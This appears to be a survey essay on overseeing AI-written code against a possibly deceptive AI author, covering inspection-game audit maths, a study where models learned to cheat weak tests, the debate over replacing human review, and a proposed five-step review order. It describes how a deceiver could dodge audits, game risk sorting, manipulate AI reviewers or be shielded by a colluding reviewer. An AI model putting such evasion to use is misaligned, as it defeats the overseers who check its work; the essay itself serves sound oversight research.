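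Catch rates at companies are likely to be lower than those in the table. On the private repositories, performance was up to 25.5% lower. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. In the open-source tasks, agents also did worse on large changes and on changes meant to fix another bug. These are weak places like those in the earlier example, and an average over all changes hides them.

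### Random inspection

An overseer can't examine everything closely. An *inspection game* is a mathematical model of this problem, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone else obeys rules they have a reason to break. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field began with the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and now also covers auditing and environmental surveillance.

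In the simplest case, suppose a change has two parts, A and B, and the overseer has time to examine only one. Close examination catches 90% of flaws in A and 60% of flaws in B, and any flaw in the unexamined part is missed. The author knows all this, but not which part the overseer will choose this time.

If the overseer examines A with probability *p*, the chance of catching a flaw in A is 0.9*p*, and the chance of catching a flaw in B is 0.6 × (1 − *p*). The author will choose whichever is lower. Raising *p* improves the first and worsens the second, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal:

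0.9*p* = 0.6 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.4.

| Overseer's rule | Flaws in A caught | Flaws in B caught | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always examine A | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Always examine B | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Toss a fair coin | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Examine A 40% of the time | 36% | 36% | 36% |

If examination catches a flaw in A at rate *a* and a flaw in B at rate *b*, the overseer should examine A with probability *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*), which gives an overall catch rate of *ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Because examination works less well in B, the overseer should examine B more often. Otherwise, the flaw would be safer there.

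Choosing at random which part to examine removes the completely safe place that any fixed rule leaves the author. But randomness can't replace a larger budget. An overseer who examined both parts every time would catch at least 60%.

The two parts may also differ in importance. If a flaw in B would do three times as much harm as one in A, the overseer should always examine B. Even when B is examined, a flaw in it does an expected 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units of harm, compared with 1 unit for a flaw in the unexamined A, so the author has no reason to switch to A.

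### How often to inspect

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applies similar reasoning to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Buying a ticket and riding without one cost the same on average when the chance of inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, that is 5%. Below that rate, a purely calculating passenger never buys a ticket.

The actual rates in Munich roughly matched the formula, but the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason Avenhaus gives is that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. Random code audits fail in the same way if the author can tell which changes people will examine, so the overseer should randomly choose which changes to audit after the author has submitted the work.

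Similarly, if an author gains *d* from sabotaging work undetected and loses *b* when caught, honesty is the better choice only when the catch rate exceeds *d* ÷ (*b* + *d*). In the example with tools X and Y, a lowest catch rate of 50% deters an author whose gain is smaller than the penalty. Tool Y raises the rate to 70%, which deters authors whose gain is up to about 2.3 times the penalty. This works only for authors who care about being caught, and a deceiver who needs a single success and does not expect to continue afterward has little reason to care.

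Heavier penalties can fail to reduce misconduct if auditors respond to them. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model an AI author and an AI auditor that each follow their own rewards. In equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its behaviour, the audit rate is

author's gain from misconduct ÷ difference in the author's reward between passing and failing an audit.

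If the author gains 1 from misconduct and loses 10 by failing an audit, the audit rate is 10%. Doubling the loss halves the audit rate to 5%. The share of honest work stays the same, because in this model it depends only on the auditor's rewards. Auditing becomes less worthwhile as the author becomes more honest, so the auditor cuts back until misconduct is worthwhile again.

An overseer can escape this by committing to an audit rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. If the inspector publicly commits to a random schedule, the other party does best to obey the rules as long as any inspections remain. An overseer therefore should not cut audits just because the last hundred found nothing.

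In the same model, very few audits achieve little. Suppose an overseer can do only one full audit over ten releases, and an author who is caught loses only the hoped-for gain. The best schedule gives every release the same one-in-ten chance of being audited, and the author still escapes detection nine times out of ten.

### When random audits failed

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives a reason not to make audits purely random. The researchers trained small language models on programming problems with a weak check that the models could cheat, such as a few tests. They also had a reliable stronger check, but used it on only a limited share of the answers that passed the weak one. At the start, about a quarter of the answers were cheats.

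In an experiment on LeetCode programming problems, about a third of the passing answers were audited and every cheat caught was penalised. When groups of answers were chosen for audit at random, cheating rose to between 36% and 52% by the end, compared with 53% without any audits. When the problems with the fewest passing answers were audited first, cheating fell almost to zero in all three runs, with about half as many audits.

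The second rule worked because of how the training assigned credit. It compared each answer with other answers to the same problem, so a successful cheat received the most credit when few others passed. Auditing problems where few answers passed therefore removed the strongest incentive to cheat. The penalty also mattered, because targeted audits did no better than random ones when the researchers merely withheld the reward from caught cheats. Even with the standard penalty, targeted audits failed when the budget covered 10% of passing answers.

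These models learned whatever the rewards encouraged and did not plan around the audits. A deceiver who knew the targeting rule could cheat on the problems it left out, but Li and colleagues did not test this. Overseers can combine targeting with randomness by choosing changes at random but giving more weight to those where a hidden flaw would most benefit the author. Avenhaus similarly concludes that arms control inspectors should work hardest where violations would most benefit the violator.

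### Should AI reviewers replace people?

Researchers disagree about where to spend additional money or time. Guo and colleagues would improve the checks before using larger reviewers. They compared using different reviewers, adding votes and changing the evidence, and only better evidence consistently improved results.

CRBugBench seems to contradict this, because changing to a stronger model helped more than anything else in the table. But its agents could search the repository and run code, while Guo and colleagues' reviewers could only read the evidence they received. Opus 5 ran code more often than GPT-5.6 sol, and in one task it installed a software development kit and built a small test to prove that a necessary file was missing from the finished program. A stronger reviewer may therefore be better partly because it makes better checks for itself.

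Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that AI agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. He presents no new data, but he makes a serious case against the common practice of having a person approve AI-written code. Such code can look consistent and still contain errors that nobody would see by reading the diff, so reviewers end up approving it because it looks right and the tests pass. Human capacity also doesn't grow with the amount of AI-written code, so as the queue gets longer, reviewers have less time for each change and their approval is weaker evidence that the code is correct.

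He adds that review takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations and often delays a change by more than a day. He thinks the defects that people would catch after an AI review no longer justify that time and delay.

Developers' reports support part of his argument. In a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of repositories in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review. Without AI review, much of the agent-written code in those projects would realistically go unreviewed.

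His answers to deception are weaker. To catch defects that one AI reviewer misses, he proposes that several independent agents must all approve a change. But models often miss the same defects, so the agents would be less independent than he needs. For blind spots shared by an AI author and an AI reviewer, he recommends models specialised in security, but specialisation doesn't show that a reviewer will report what it finds. He also acknowledges that text in a submitted change could manipulate an AI reviewer and that no complete defence exists.

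*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) asks "what independent evidence remains?" if one model writes a change and another approves it. It rejects having a person read every line and recommends more checks for riskier changes. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) would keep human approval, especially for changes that affect security or the system's overall design. The CRBugBench paper accepts "lights-off" operation only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. Half of the developers in the survey already required extra human review for high-risk changes.

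Monperrus would also keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, so the two sides are closer than his title suggests. They disagree about the default for all other changes and about who decides which changes are high-risk. Who decides matters more when the author is deceptive, because the author can learn from the sorting where people won't look.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that does this kind of sorting with a series of safety checks, a risk score and an AI review. By default, only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk scores can skip human review, and a failure at any stage sends the change to a person. This design is cautious about honest mistakes, but its worst-case catch rate against a deceiver also depends on whether an author can make a harmful change score as low-risk. If people also audited a random sample of the lowest-risk changes, a deceiver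 couldn't be certain of avoiding human review.

### The evidence that would decide it

The disagreement over human review depends mainly on how many planted defects people would catch in changes that a strong AI reviewer had approved. If they would catch almost none, Monperrus is right that routine human review wastes time. If they would catch many, removing them would make it easier for any author who knows what the AI reviewer misses to get defects through.

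CRBugBench gives a partial answer for accidental bugs. Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, so people still added something. The researchers also calculate that people and the best agent, Opus 5, would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. They built the benchmark so that people had caught exactly half of the bugs, and they added the 64.2% of the other half that Opus 5 found. The total does not show how well people and AI would work together on new changes, and people with a long queue of AI-written code might catch fewer bugs than those earlier reviewers did.

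The main uncertainty in the case for better checks is how often an overseer can get a decisive one. Guo and colleagues' automatic checks settled fewer than a third of their cases. Checks deserve most of the budget if newer models can produce reliable tests for most changes; otherwise, the quality of the final reviewer matters more.

One experiment could address both disputes. Researchers would give authors a description of the overseer's tools, let them plant defects, and mix the defective changes with many good ones. Separate overseers would then review the same set, one using better checks, one a stronger AI reviewer, and one human auditors, all at the same false-alarm rate and total cost. None of the studies discussed here has made this comparison.

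### A proposed order

Until somebody does, the following order seems reasonable. It starts with steps that take little effort and give conclusive results, so that people spend their time on changes the other steps can't settle.

The first tool should be a program that automatically rejects any change that makes a trustworthy check fail. Strong evidence supports this for accidental defects. The program must confirm that the change caused the failure, because in Guo and colleagues' early trials an unrelated error led a reviewer to reject four of five correct patches. This step alone has little worst-case value against a capable deceiver, who can avoid failing any check known in advance.

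Passing a check should never count as approval. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes 12 small programming tasks, each with a correct version and a version with a planted gap. All 24 versions passed their formal proofs because the proved statements did not cover the gaps.

**2. Account for every changed line.** Before anyone approves a change, the overseer should know which changed lines no reviewer has opened and no test has run. Software can keep most of this record automatically. The evidence is moderate and correlational. In *CyberDual*, reviewers missed many planted defects without ever looking at the relevant code, particularly in long histories. In CRBugBench's ordinary pull requests, agents nearly always opened the faulty file but still often misdiagnosed the bug. This step therefore matters most for large changes, though a reviewer who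 opens the faulty code may still miss the defect.

**3. The overseer should run tests the author has not seen.** The overseer, or a model that had no part in writing the code, should derive them from the original request. They should cover what must never happen as well as what the change should do. *AI-driven Software Development* warns that code and tests produced in the same model session may share mistaken assumptions. There is little direct evidence that tests hidden from the author catch planted defects.

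Overseers can catch more faults per audit by turning each fault they confirm into a reusable test. *TestJack* (2026) describes this method for checking the results of coding benchmarks. An auditor examines a randomly chosen submission that passed the official tests. If the auditor confirms a fault, the test that exposed it runs on all the remaining submissions and removes any others that fail. The auditor then picks another at random. A software project could keep such tests private and run them on every later change.

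**4. A reviewer from another developer.** There is moderate evidence that a second reviewer helps, and unusually, it comes from planted defects, in *CyberDual*. On CRBugBench's accidental bugs, three reviews by a mixture of models did slightly worse than three by the same model. The better reason to mix developers is that another company's model is less likely to share the author's aims, although nobody has measured how much less likely. If the first reviewer is an older model, replacing it with a stronger one may be a better choice than adding a second.

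**5. People audit the remainder.** People should examine changes that the earlier steps could not settle, all high-risk changes, and a random sample of everything that passed. The evidence that human auditors catch well-planted defects is weak, and the reading experiments give little reason for optimism. People come last because their time is scarce, but they are the only reviewers in this list who are not AI models, so they may not have a weakness or an aim that the models share. The random sample also lets the overseer estimate what the other steps are missing.

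At every step, the overseer has to remember that detailed feedback can help a dishonest author as well as an honest one.

A change should go through the checks in this order, but the budget need not follow it. Once all five steps exist, extra money should go toward the kind of defect with the lowest catch rate. For memory errors, that could mean more time running the code. For access control, where general-purpose analysers catch almost nothing, it could mean paying somebody who knows the business to write down who may see what, and turning those rules into private tests. The overseer can estimate the catch rates by planting harmless defects of each kind and counting how many get through, although this won't expose a reviewer that protects the author.
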